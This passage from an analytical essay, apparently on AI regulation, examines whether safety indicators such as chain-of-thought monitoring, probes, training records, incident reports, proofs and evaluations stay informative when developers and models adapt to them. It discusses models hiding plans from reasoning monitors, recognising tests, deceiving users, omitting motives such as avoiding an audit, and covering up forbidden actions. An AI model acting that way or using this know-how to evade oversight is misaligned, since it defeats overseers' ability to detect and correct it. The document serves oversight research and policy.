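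These neurons also come from models whose developers gained nothing from how the neurons looked. All the evidence that neurons are readable corresponds to λ = 0 in the worked example.

### Visible reasoning

People can read a chain of thought without special tools, and it often contains evidence of misbehaviour. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, monitoring the chain of thought for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring a model's actions and outputs alone. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended investing in this kind of monitoring but warned that the opportunity might be fragile.

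There is also reason to hope that the relation is structural, because it may rest on a limit to what the model can do. If a model can't carry out a complicated fraud without working through the steps in writing, the plan has to appear somewhere in the text, even if the developer would prefer a clean transcript. For instance, if a model had to write out its reasoning for any task that takes a person more than five minutes, an overseer might miss a quick lie but should see signs of a scheme that takes a person two hours to plan.

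That limit is changing. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) tracks how well models solve problems without written reasoning, and how well they can control what their written reasoning shows, at different stages of development. Models that predict text better after their initial training are also better at solving problems without written reasoning, and some changes to their architecture help too. Later in development, reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase models' control over their written reasoning. The researchers call both measures imperfect proxies but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor by reading their reasoning.

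Recent models fit this conclusion. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI's safety report for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, describes a decrease in incriminating information in the model's chain of thought.

Developers can break the indicator without doing anything underhand. Better prediction of text is one of their main goals, so breaking the indicator costs them nothing and may well earn them money. A rule could add to the damage by encouraging developers to train visible reasoning to look good, which can make it less informative. A Google document quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) reports this effect in a small training run.

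The evidence on control looked better in March 2026, when OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* argued that a model unable to shape its reasoning on request would have trouble hiding a plan in it. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) weakens this reassurance by showing that success on many of the control tasks depended strongly on whether a model could depart from its usual opening words. A model that fails for such a superficial reason may be close to succeeding. The study also found no uniform relation between control and how informative a model's reasoning was, so a low control score is reassuring only if researchers know why the model failed.

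Developers may be able to repair some of the damage. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an additional stage of training that rewards a model when its chain of thought helps a reader predict its answer. The method doesn't use a monitor, so it doesn't teach the model to satisfy one. It improved monitoring in three models whose reasoning researchers had deliberately made less informative, and also in models with undamaged reasoning.

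This is promising, but a model's reasoning can predict its answer perfectly and still leave out the motive. For example, a model might write "I will recommend the cheaper supplier" and then do so, without mentioning that it expects the recommendation to help it avoid an audit.

Visible reasoning does better on the fourth question than the other indicators, because researchers have already built ways to detect when it fails. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released test data and code that outsiders can use on new models. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, wants every leading developer to follow OpenAI in publishing the length of task a model can do without written reasoning, and how that length changes as the model's text prediction improves. With those figures, a regulator could decide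 in advance how much ability without written reasoning would make it stop relying on the written reasoning. The tests are limited, however, because a monitor that spots an ordinary clue in a chain of thought may still miss a deliberate omission, as *The First Few Tokens Matter* points out.

### Records of training

A record of how a developer trained a model describes past events, so the model can't change it by recognising a test. The record can also cover causes of safety, such as cleaning the training data. An auditor can compare it with the data, the code and saved copies of the model.

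For a record of training practices to be a structural indicator, each practice must have about the same effect on every new model. The work on forgetting gives reason to doubt this. A developer could truthfully record that it had trained a model to forget how to attack computer networks, and the model might still have most of that knowledge. Until researchers can predict how a given kind of training changes a model's tendencies, even a perfect record is weak evidence of alignment.

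Records can also be wrong by accident. OpenAI disclosed that it had unintentionally graded models' chains of thought during reinforcement learning, and analysed whether this had made the chains of thought less informative. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. The episode is partly reassuring, because OpenAI had enough evidence for an outsider to assess the consequences. But if OpenAI had certified, before discovering the mistake, that it never graded chains of thought, its staff would have believed the certificate even though it was false.

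Deliberate falsification is the greater threat once a release depends on the record. A false entry takes almost no computing power, but everyone who knows about it must stay silent, and the developer could face legal penalties if one of them talks. A developer could also follow a practice in name only, or move the training it doesn't want to report into a stage the rule doesn't mention.

An auditor could look for false entries in the training record by rerunning parts of the training. Suppose a developer has saved a copy of its model at 10,000 points. The auditor picks a stretch between two copies at random, repeats it with the recorded data and checks whether the result is close enough to the next copy. If the developer has falsified 1% of the stretches, 100 reruns would have about a 63% chance of catching at least one, and 300 reruns about a 95% chance. But if the developer falsified only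 one stretch, 300 reruns would have only a 3% chance of finding it. To judge whether a result is close enough, the auditor would also need to know how much two runs can differ when nothing has been falsified.

### Incidents in actual use

Incidents have a large advantage over every other candidate indicator because they measure safety directly. If a model deletes a customer's records and lies about it, the behaviour has already occurred in actual use, so there is no question of whether it would carry over. A developer that truly reduces such incidents has made its model safer, whatever its motives.

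A regulator sees reports, though, and the number of reports is

incidents × share that someone notices × share of those that the developer reports

Reports track safety only if the last two factors stay about the same. A rule that penalises reports gives developers a reason to reduce both, and noticing less is easy. A company can save money by searching its usage logs less often or making complaints harder to file, much as mortgage lenders saved money when they stopped asking questions. Among companies with equally many incidents, the one that looks hardest for them will appear the most dangerous. A company with four incidents that notices half of them will file as many reports as one with two incidents that notices both.

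Even with complete reporting, serious incidents may be too rare to compare companies reliably. Suppose one company's models cause two serious incidents a year on average, another's cause four, and the incidents occur independently. The more dangerous company would have no more incidents than the safer one in about 27% of years. Minor incidents are more common and would give a clearer comparison, but a regulator who relies on them has to assume that a company with few minor incidents will also have few serious ones.

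Incident reports also arrive late. If a model plants a subtle flaw in a program, the owner may take a year to find it, and by then the developer will probably have replaced the model more than once. The regulator then has to make a decision about a new model using evidence about an old one.

Lindsey writes that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. To find out why such an incident happened, investigators often need to know what the model was "thinking" at the time. Incident reports are therefore of little use for judging alignment without probes or chains of thought, which can fail in their own ways.

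A regulator could adapt the standard statistical method for estimating how many cases a record has missed. Suppose a developer's log search finds 40 incidents, a separate channel for users' complaints finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The log search found 12 of the 30 incidents that users reported, or 40%. If it found the same share of all incidents, there were about 100 in total, and 42 of them are on neither list. If the overlap fell from year to year, that would suggest that the developer or its users had stopped looking. The estimate is too low if both lists tend to miss inconspicuous incidents, especially successful deception, which is the least conspicuous kind.

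### Proofs of a narrow property

A mathematical proof holds whatever incentives the developer or the model has. It can also cover far more cases than testing. If a system accepts 50-word messages from a vocabulary of 1,000 words, there are 10¹⁵⁰ possible messages, and a proof can cover all of them, while an evaluator could try only a negligible fraction. In terms of the definition of structural relationships, the proved property survives every change that leaves the proof's assumptions true.

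Proofs are most practical for the ordinary software around a model. Suppose a company lets a model pay its bills, but every payment passes through a short program. Engineers prove that this program never sends more than $1,000 in one payment unless a person enters a secret key. The proof doesn't depend on the model, so it remains valid when the developer retrains or replaces the model. A proof about the model's own parameters would be harder to produce, and the developer would need a new one after every update.

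Such a property falls far short of alignment. A model could steal more than $100,000 without contradicting the proof, by making 101 payments of $999 or by persuading an employee to enter the key. The engineers could add a daily limit and prove that the system enforces it, but the model could still leak the company's bids to a competitor. To prove alignment itself, someone would have to state mathematically what a system's developers and users intend, including for situations they have never considered, and nobody knows how to do that.

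A rule that rewarded proofs would lead developers to prove whatever was easiest. They might also move risky activity into parts of the system that the proof doesn't cover. They could easily get round a badly chosen property, even though they couldn't break the theorem itself. A single payment of $1,001 without the key would show that an assumption was false, perhaps because the hardware had a fault, but the proof would not reveal the 101 smaller payments.

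Proofs are therefore better suited to limiting the damage a misaligned model can do than to showing that a model is aligned. That is enough for some decisions. For example, a regulator doesn't need to know a model's goals to determine whether it can move money without approval.

### Testing what developers understand

In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, published earlier in 2023, Hubinger proposed a different target for regulators. Evaluators would assess how well a developer understands what sort of model it has produced and why training produced it. They would combine this with capability tests and demand more understanding as models became more capable.

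The reasoning is that detecting deception requires outwitting a capable model, whereas preventing it during training may not. If regulators accepted good test behaviour as proof of safety, developers would have little reason to work on prevention. Requiring developers to understand their models would give them a reason. Other industries already expect manufacturers to know how their products work, so the public would probably find this requirement reasonable.

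Understanding is hard to measure. One option is to ask developers to name the parts of a model responsible for a behaviour, then check whether those parts are enough to reproduce it, but a developer could pass by naming the entire model. Another option is to have developers predict how a new model will behave. But developers who make good predictions about everyday tasks may still fail to predict the behaviour of a model that acts differently only when a rare opportunity arises, and the RSA-2048 example shows why evaluators may be unable to create that opportunity in a test.

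A more promising option is an auditing game, in which one team gives a model a hidden flaw and another tries to find it. Results from Shone and Dunlap suggest that auditors are getting better at this. Developers would adapt to these games too, by practising on the kinds of flaw that examiners tend to plant. The measurement would remain useful only if skill at finding planted flaws carried over to flaws that arise by accident, which are the ones a regulator cares about.

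The proposal moves the problem from the model to its developer. This helps because a company can't easily fake an explanation that survives questioning by people with full access to the model. But a developer might understand exactly why its model deceives customers and release it anyway, so a regulator would have to ask what the developer found as well as how thoroughly it investigated.

The table applies the four questions to each candidate. "Shown" means that an experiment or a logical argument supports the entry, sometimes only for small models or indirect measures. All other entries are conjecture.

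| Candidate | Relation that must hold | Adaptations that threaten it | Cost of breaking it | What would reveal a break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal workings | Probes miss about as many lies in use as in tests (conjecture) | Training on a probe's verdicts (shown in a small model); new architectures (conjecture) | Low with a weak probe (shown in a small model); unknown for leading models | Unusual scores (shown in one experiment); probes kept out of training (conjecture) |
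| Visible reasoning | Models write out any plan they can't form silently (conjecture) | Better text prediction and some new architectures (shown through proxies) | Nothing, because ordinary progress is enough (shown through proxies) | Public tests can show a decline (shown); whether they catch deliberate omission is conjecture |
| Training records | A recorded practice has the same effect on every model (conjecture, and doubtful for forgetting) | Accidental errors (shown); false or partial records (conjecture) | Little computing power, but a legal risk (conjecture) | Rerunning random parts of the training (conjecture) |
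| Incidents | The shares of incidents noticed and reported stay the same (conjecture) | Looking less hard (conjecture) | Less than nothing, because looking costs money (conjecture) | A falling overlap between independent lists (conjecture) |
| Proofs | The property holds if the assumptions do (shown); it tracks alignment (conjecture) | Harm that the property doesn't cover (shown by example) | Impossible for the theorem (shown); possibly low for getting round it (conjecture) | A violation exposes a false assumption (shown); harm outside the property stays hidden (shown) |
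| Developers' understanding | Skill at finding planted flaws carries over to accidental ones (conjecture) | Practising on typical planted flaws (conjecture) | Unknown | Misconduct that the developer failed to predict (conjecture) |

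## Predicting adaptation instead of escaping it

Every candidate indicator can fail under some adaptation, so a regulator may have to use one whose relation to safety will change. Lucas's remedy was to estimate how the relationship depends on the rule, a dependence he wrote as θ(λ). Economists have since worked out how to do this for formulas that score people on data they can alter, and one group has tried the method on real people.

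### Judging a formula on the data it would produce

Almost fifty years after the joke in Sydney, Goodhart returned to his law in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023). Hennessy and Goodhart consider a statistician who has unmanipulated historical data and publishes a formula to predict an outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay. Future applicants know the formula and can alter their data, at a cost that the statistician also knows. Altering the data does not change the outcome.

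In the simplest case, changing a figure by an amount a costs ca²/2, where c measures how hard the figure is to alter. If the formula gives that figure a weight of β, the change raises the prediction by βa. An applicant keeps going until the next bit of change costs as much as it gains, which happens at a = β/c. The prediction is then too high by β × β/c, and with several figures the errors add up:

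error = β₁²/c₁ + β₂²/c₂ + …

Suppose a regulator predicts safety from a deception test with a weight of 0.6 and a sabotage test with a weight of 0.3. Each point of predicted safety is worth 1 to a developer, and c is 0.5 for both tests. Developers will raise the first score by 1.2 and the second by 0.6, so every prediction will be 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.9 too high. The regulator can subtract 0.9 from each prediction, and the formula will be as accurate as it was on honest data.

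The regulator needs a different correction when large figures are easier to inflate than small ones, as Hennessy and Goodhart think may be true of financial statements. For example, a developer that spent 10,000 hours on safety testing could add 100 imaginary hours more easily than one that spent 200. Everyone then inflates by the same percentage, so the regulator has to lower the weight instead of subtracting a constant. With c at 0.5, a weight of 0.6 would fall to about 0.35.

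Both corrections come from one general procedure. The statistician picks a candidate set of weights, works out how each person in the historical data would have altered their figures in response to them, and checks how well the weights predict outcomes from the altered figures. The statistician repeats this for many candidates and keeps the one that predicts best. Unlike ordinary statistical fitting, which uses the same data for every candidate, this procedure tests each candidate on the data it would cause.

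The correction doesn't stop the gaming. In the example, each developer spends 0.45 on raising its scores and gains nothing, because the regulator subtracts the effect. But a developer that stopped would look worse than it is. A statistician who cares only about accuracy ignores this waste and chooses heavier weights than would be best for everyone. Spreading the weight across tests reduces the waste. If one formula puts 0.6 on the deception test alone and another puts 0.6 on the sabotage test alone, replacing either with their average, which puts 0.3 on each test, halves what developers spend on gaming.

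Hennessy and Goodhart assume that the statistician knows how hard gaming is. If developers in the example could game the tests twice as easily as the regulator thought, predictions would be 1.8 too high and the correction would remove only half the error. The simple corrections also assume that gaming is equally hard for everyone, so they can't fix a ranking that is wrong because some developers game the tests more than others.

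### A field experiment in Kenya

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), measured the costs of gaming and built them into a formula. The later version of the study, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), has revised figures and a more modest title.

Many Kenyans borrow from apps that set loan sizes based on how a person uses their phone. Some borrowers figure out what the apps reward. According to a news report that Björkegren and colleagues cite, one fraudster used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's formula and took $30,000 in a day. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they built an app that recorded phone use and paid people according to what it inferred about them. They recruited 1,557 people in Nairobi.

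They first measured how hard each behaviour was to change. In some weeks the app paid participants regardless of what they did, and in others it paid them for one randomly chosen behaviour, for example 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. Sending texts was easiest to change. The cost parameter, c in the formula above, was about 14 times as high for making calls as for sending texts, and more than twice as high for receiving calls as for making them. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability could change their behaviour twice as easily as someone at the 10th.

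The app then offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if it predicted, for instance, that they had a high income or scored well on an intelligence test. It used either a standard formula or one that accounted for gaming, and it showed the formula to some participants but not others. The standard formula for income rewarded making calls and penalised sending texts. The formula that accounted for gaming kept most of the reward for calls but cut the penalty for texts by almost three quarters, because people could easily send fewer.

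The table shows the typical error in the payments, averaged over all the characteristics that the app tried to guess.

| Formula | Hidden from participants | Shown to participants |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Anticipates gaming | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Showing people the standard formula increased its error by 23%. If a regulator had switched to the other formula and published it at the same time, the error would have risen by only 9.3%. The difference between the two published formulas is statistically significant when the researchers combine all characteristics, but for income alone it could be due to chance.

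This is good evidence that anticipating gaming can work outside a simulation. The gain was modest, though, and phone use was a poor indicator even without gaming, since it explained only about 3% of the variation in income. The model of behaviour was also better at choosing a formula than at forecasting the error gaming would cause. It predicted an error of $4.02 for its own formula when published, close to the actual $4.13, but for the standard formula it predicted $7.78, far above the actual $4.64. A regulator using it to decide whether an existing indicator was still usable would have been much too pessimistic.

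Much of the improvement came from allowing for differences in gaming ability that the researchers could not observe. Without that allowance, the model forecast the formulas' errors no better than an assumption that nobody would game them. The researchers chose the size of the allowance by judgement, then checked it against several weeks of results.

They also compared their method with dropping the behaviours that were easiest to change, which is close to looking for a structural indicator. In simulations, dropping them sometimes made predictions worse, because behaviour that people can fake may still be informative. A regulator may therefore do better by giving a gameable deception test a small weight than by discarding it.

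### Performative prediction and stable points

Companies usually deal with gaming more simply, by refitting their formula after people have responded to it. Computer scientists call it *performative prediction* when a prediction rule changes the behaviour it predicts. A rule is at a *stable point* if it is the best fit to the behaviour it causes, so refitting gives the same rule.

Let D(r) be the data that arise when rule r is in force, and let L(r′, D) be the average error of rule r′ on data D. Rule r is stable if no other rule has a smaller average error on D(r). The most accurate rule in practice is the one with the smallest L(r, D(r)), where the data change with the rule. A stable rule may not be the most accurate one, because someone who refits a rule to the current data ignores how people will respond to the next version.

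Refitting may never settle. In one of Björkegren and colleagues' simulations, the most informative of three behaviours was also the easiest to change. The first rule gave it a weight of 3.01. The rule's average squared error was 0.25 on the original data but about 4,200 once people responded. Refitting cut the weight to almost zero and the error to about 1,500. The next refit brought the weight back to 3.01, and the rule was still fluctuating after a thousand rounds. A rule designed to account for gaming had an error of about 7. The researchers chose these numbers to show how bad the results can get. In simulations based on the Kenyan data, refitting came close to their method after about four rounds, then got worse.

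Even a stable rule may not be the most accurate. Suppose each point of *predicted* safety in the earlier worked example is worth 2 to a developer, so a point on the test is worth 2 times the slope of the regulator's line. As the regulator refits the line, its slope goes from 0.80 to 0.53, then to 0.65 and 0.60, and settles at about 0.61. The regulator would predict slightly better by committing to a slope of 0.54, because a lower slope discourages gaming. The table assumes the regulator has corrected the average error in each case.

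| Slope | How the regulator chose it | Average squared error | Average real safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | Fitted before the rule | 2.44 | 6.6 |
| 0.61 | Refitted until stable | 1.54 | 6.2 |
| 0.54 | Chosen in advance to minimise error | 1.48 | 6.1 |

In this example, the most accurate rule also leads to the least safety, because a lower slope weakens the reward for both safety work and gaming. Anyone who designs a rule purely to predict well may therefore lose some of the improvement it was meant to bring about.

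A rule can even be stable because it does harm. A regulator might predict that small developers' models will be unsafe and refuse to approve them whatever they score. Small developers would then have little reason to spend money on safety, so their models would be unsafe and the prediction would look accurate every year. If the regulator had been willing to approve their models, the developers might have invested in safety, and the opposite prediction could have been just as accurate.

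### Tests that leave something out

These methods assume that the regulator's data cover everything that matters. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, studies what happens when the data don't. An evaluator knows only some of the tasks that matter to society. It publishes a scoring method, and a developer then builds whichever model will score best. In this setup, a higher score on a task always means better performance at that task, so the developer can't cheat.

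They prove that if the published test is fixed and omits any task, no scoring method can guarantee that the developer will build the best model for society. This is because any model that falls short of the top score could do extremely well on an omitted task that matters a great deal. That model would then be the best for society, but the developer would build a higher-scoring one. A fixed test can still lead to a good model if skills carry over from the tested tasks to the omitted ones, but an evaluator who sees only the tested tasks can't be sure that they do.

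Drawing tasks at random from a hidden pool helps, but developers gradually learn what to expect. Truong and colleagues call the resulting loss to society misalignment, meaning a mismatch between what the developer builds and what society needs, rather than between a model's aims and its users' intentions. They show that it is at most

4B × n / (n + N)

Here n is the number of tasks the developer has observed, N is the number of tasks that matter, and B is the largest possible difference between two models' performance on one task. The result assumes that the developer knows about all the tasks and at first expects each to appear in proportion to its importance.

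The formula gives an upper bound on the loss, so the actual loss may grow more slowly or not at all. The loss can never exceed B, so the bound stops being informative once the developer has seen a third of the tasks, because the formula then gives more than B. With 400 tasks that matter and ten shown in each round, that would happen in the fourteenth round.

An evaluator can keep the loss down by adding tasks that it had neglected. In each round of the model, the evaluator finds a neglected task and moves a fixed share of its testing towards that task and similar ones. If the share is 10%, only about 12% of the original mismatch remains after 20 rounds, plus some error because the evaluator finds these tasks partly by chance. The ceiling then eventually falls. Truong and colleagues suggest that evaluators could find neglected tasks through incident reports and regular audits.

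They tested these predictions in a simulation based on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. They used 48 AI models' answers to estimate how much each question depended on each of eight underlying skills, then built a pool of 400 tasks. The evaluator knew about 90 of them, which covered only four of the skills. A simulated developer divided a fixed budget among the eight skills over 200 rounds. The loss kept growing when the evaluator never added tasks, and it grew faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks per round. When the evaluator shifted 10% or 20% of its testing in each round, the loss rose at first and then fell.

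No real developers took part, and none of the tasks measured safety. The fixed budget also forces a developer to neglect one skill to improve another, whereas improving honesty in one setting may not require neglecting it in others. Still, the problem the theorem describes would remain even if nobody could game a deception test. If the test covers financial advice but not medical advice, a developer can legitimately earn a high score without stopping the model from lying about medicine.

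Real evaluators may also add tasks too slowly. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a well-known collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years, while researchers produced hundreds every year. New tasks also would not help against a model that can tell it is being tested even when it has never seen the test before.

### What a regulator would have to know

To use Hennessy and Goodhart's correction, a regulator needs to know how much it costs developers to raise a score without making their models safer. Björkegren and colleagues estimated the equivalent for phone use by varying rewards at random, using almost 8,000 person-weeks of data. A dozen AI developers each releasing four models a year would take about 166 years to supply as many observations. A regulator would also find it hard to justify giving competing companies different pass marks at random.

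Fewer observations might be enough for a rough average. In their online appendix, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) repeatedly re-estimated the costs of changing each behaviour, each time using only one randomly chosen week per participant. Averaged over many draws, the costs were almost the same as before. But the estimated effect of technical skill on gaming ability varied so much between draws that even its direction was uncertain. A regulator with little data might therefore learn how gameable a test is on average but not which companies are best at gaming it.

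The researchers in Kenya used their estimates to set the formulas that later paid some of the same participants, but none of the more than a thousand participants could shift those estimates much alone. One of a dozen AI developers could shift a regulator's estimates, and it would know that the regulator was going to use them to set future rules. A company could game less while the regulator was measuring, so that the regulator would underestimate the gaming and correct too little for it.

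The researchers knew participants' incomes from a survey, and nobody could raise their income by sending fewer texts. A regulator, however, does not observe how often a released model deceives people, and that rate may change in response to the rule. If scores improve, the regulator needs later evidence from actual use to tell how much of the improvement is real. If a rule is already in force, the regulator must also estimate how developers would behave without it. According to the appendix, this estimate is more sensitive to mistakes in the model.

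Asking people to predict gaming costs is a cheaper way to estimate them. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, including researchers and online survey workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to the rewards. The correlation between the predicted and measured costs was only 0.30. Yet in a simulation of a published formula for income, using the predicted costs reduced the error from $3.88 to $3.64, while using the measured costs reduced it to $3.59. The predicted costs made no difference for the formula that estimated intelligence.

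An AI regulator could also pay an independent team to game a deception test. The team would take an openly available model, try to lower its lying rate on the test without making it more honest elsewhere, and record how much time and computing power this took. A leading developer would probably need less of both, because its staff know their own models better, and the estimate would need updating as methods improved. But the regulator could use even a rough estimate to tell whether gaming the test takes an afternoon or a year.

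### Declared assumptions and tests that expire

A regulator that can't estimate how an indicator will change can at least make developers state their assumptions. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that developers publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, and that outside experts review the justifications. A developer that couldn't justify its assumptions would have to stop development.

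Most of the assumptions Barnett and Thiergart list concern dangerous capabilities. One is that evaluators have thought of every way a model could cause harm. Another is that a model which fails a test task would also fail the dangerous task that the test stands for. For future models, developers also assume that warning signs will appear early enough for them to stop. Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify some of these assumptions when the danger comes from human criminals, whose methods experts can study. They see no clear way to justify them for a model acting on its own, which might find methods no human would think of.

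The EU's Code already requires developers to describe the foreseeable conditions under which their case for releasing a model would fail. Barnett and Thiergart's proposal is stricter because an inadequate answer would halt development. Their list includes the possibility that a model deliberately underperforms, but it omits the possibility that a developer changes its methods because a rule relies on the score. A regulator could add this and require evidence that the score still predicts the model's behaviour in use when a release depends on it.

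The proposal's weakness is that someone has to decide when a justification is good enough. Developers would learn which arguments reviewers accept, just as they learn what raises a score. Barnett and Thiergart believe that many of the assumptions cannot currently be justified, so a regulator who applied their standard strictly would stop much of the work on advanced AI now. They accept that consequence, but a regulator who doesn't would be tempted to approve weak justifications.

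Other proposals concern the regulator's own instruments. In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco compare AI oversight with the Hubble Space Telescope, which NASA launched in 1990 with a misshapen mirror. Faulty testing equipment had confirmed the mirror's shape before launch, and nobody had made an effective independent check. The essay recommends regular reviews of whether each metric still tracks what it should, several evaluators with different incentives, and sunset clauses, under which a benchmark lapses unless someone shows that it still works.

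Reviewers would look for warning signs such as sudden jumps to near-perfect scores, shrinking differences between the best models, and benchmark gains that do not show up in actual use. These signs can mislead, since differences between scores may shrink because every developer has solved the problem, or grow because of uneven gaming, as in the worked example. Comparing scores with actual use is more reliable, but monitoring after release is still underdeveloped, according to a March 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that the essay cites.

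Experience with older regulation suggests that sunset clauses would be more useful than reviews alone. Yearly checks against actual defaults did not correct the German banks' models. A review has little effect if the indicator stays in force regardless of the findings. Under a sunset clause, the indicator lapses unless those who want to keep it produce evidence for it. European fuel ratings might not have drifted so far from fuel use on the road if they had lapsed whenever nobody could show that the two matched.

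The essay overstates its case when it calls the decay of metrics inevitable, since some rankings of AI models have held up under years of competition. Its recommendations don't depend on that claim, because an indicator that might fail is still worth reviewing. The essay concedes that no AI governance institution can currently work this way.

### Whether to rely on evaluations at all

Some campaigners for strict AI regulation think it is a mistake to build rules around evaluations. They argue that an evaluation protects nobody unless a bad result has consequences, and that outside evaluations have never stopped a company from releasing a model. They also say that testing takes up money and talented people that could go toward campaigning for binding laws.

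Defenders of evaluation reply that the EU, California and New York now have laws, and that evaluators' work helped bring them about. Legislators are also more willing to require a test that somebody already knows how to run. This reply is stronger now that the European Commission can restrict a model's access to the market, but the Commission has no duty to do so after a bad result.

The critics' deeper objection is about who bears the burden of proof. Under most evaluation schemes, a company may go ahead unless someone shows that its model is dangerous. The critics want companies to show that their models are safe, because many experts think advanced AI could kill everyone and nobody knows how to rule this out. Defenders often sympathise but expect such a rule to take time. Since 1962, American drug makers have had to prove that a drug is effective as well as safe before selling it, but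 Congress imposed this requirement only after a public scandal, and it built on decades of weaker regulation.

Moving the burden of proof to companies would not stop them from adapting. A company that had to prove its model safe would still present test scores, training records and explanations, and it would have even more reason to make them look good. But moving the burden would change the outcome when the evidence is uninformative. If a model recognises 96% of its tests as tests and passes all of them, a regulator that must prove danger has to allow the release, while one that demands proof of safety can refuse it. The less a regulator can trust its indicators, the more this choice matters. Demanding proof would also keep some safe and useful models from ever reaching the public.

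The critics also doubt that evaluators are independent. Outside evaluators usually rely on companies for access to unreleased models, and staff move between the two. Defenders answer that banks and their regulators also exchange staff, because few people have the necessary expertise. That is a fair defence of hiring from the industry, but it doesn't address access. An evaluator that could lose access by publishing harsh findings has its own reason to keep using a test that has stopped working. A law guaranteeing access could fix this.

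Barnett and Thiergart take a position between the two sides. They would keep running evaluations even when developers can't justify the assumptions behind them, but would not accept the results as evidence of safety. This makes sense for alignment tests, because a model that lies in a test has shown that it can behave badly, while a model that passes may only have adapted. A regulator could therefore block models that fail without automatically approving those that pass. Developers would still try to avoid failing, so the tests would catch fewer dangerous models over time. The regulator would also need some other basis for approving models that pass.
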